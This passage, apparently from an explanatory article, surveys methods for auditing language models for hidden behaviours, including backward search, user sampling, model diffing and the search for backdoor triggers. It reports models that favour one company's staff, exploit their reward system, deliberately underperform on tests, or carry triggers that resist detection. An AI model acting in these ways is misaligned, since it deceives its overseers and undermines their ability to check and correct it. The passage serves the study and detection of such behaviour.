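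Backward search is more useful once the auditor has a guess. The agent could turn each of its ten guesses into a description of an output, then train an investigator to find prompts that produce it. This would help confirm a guess, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that forming the right guess was harder. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming problems in one model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing.

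User sampling can help with that first step by giving the auditor likely prompts without requiring a known output. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, the sampled messages often came from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it with ordinary chat alone.

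Other audits suggest that results depend on the kind of access auditors have. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams in a 2025 exercise discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. Researchers in a third project compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training, and an AI agent used the differences to identify the subject of that training much more accurately than by prompting. This method requires a copy of the model from before the training, which an outside auditor may not have.

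### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have triggers that no efficient search will find, so no efficient method is guaranteed to find every failure in every network. But this result is about networks deliberately built to hide a trigger, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

Ordinarily trained models can also be hard to search. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge planted their triggers through training rather than cryptography, and the winning team still recovered almost none of them. However, learned triggers tend to be less exact than cryptographic ones, and a search has more ways to succeed when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.
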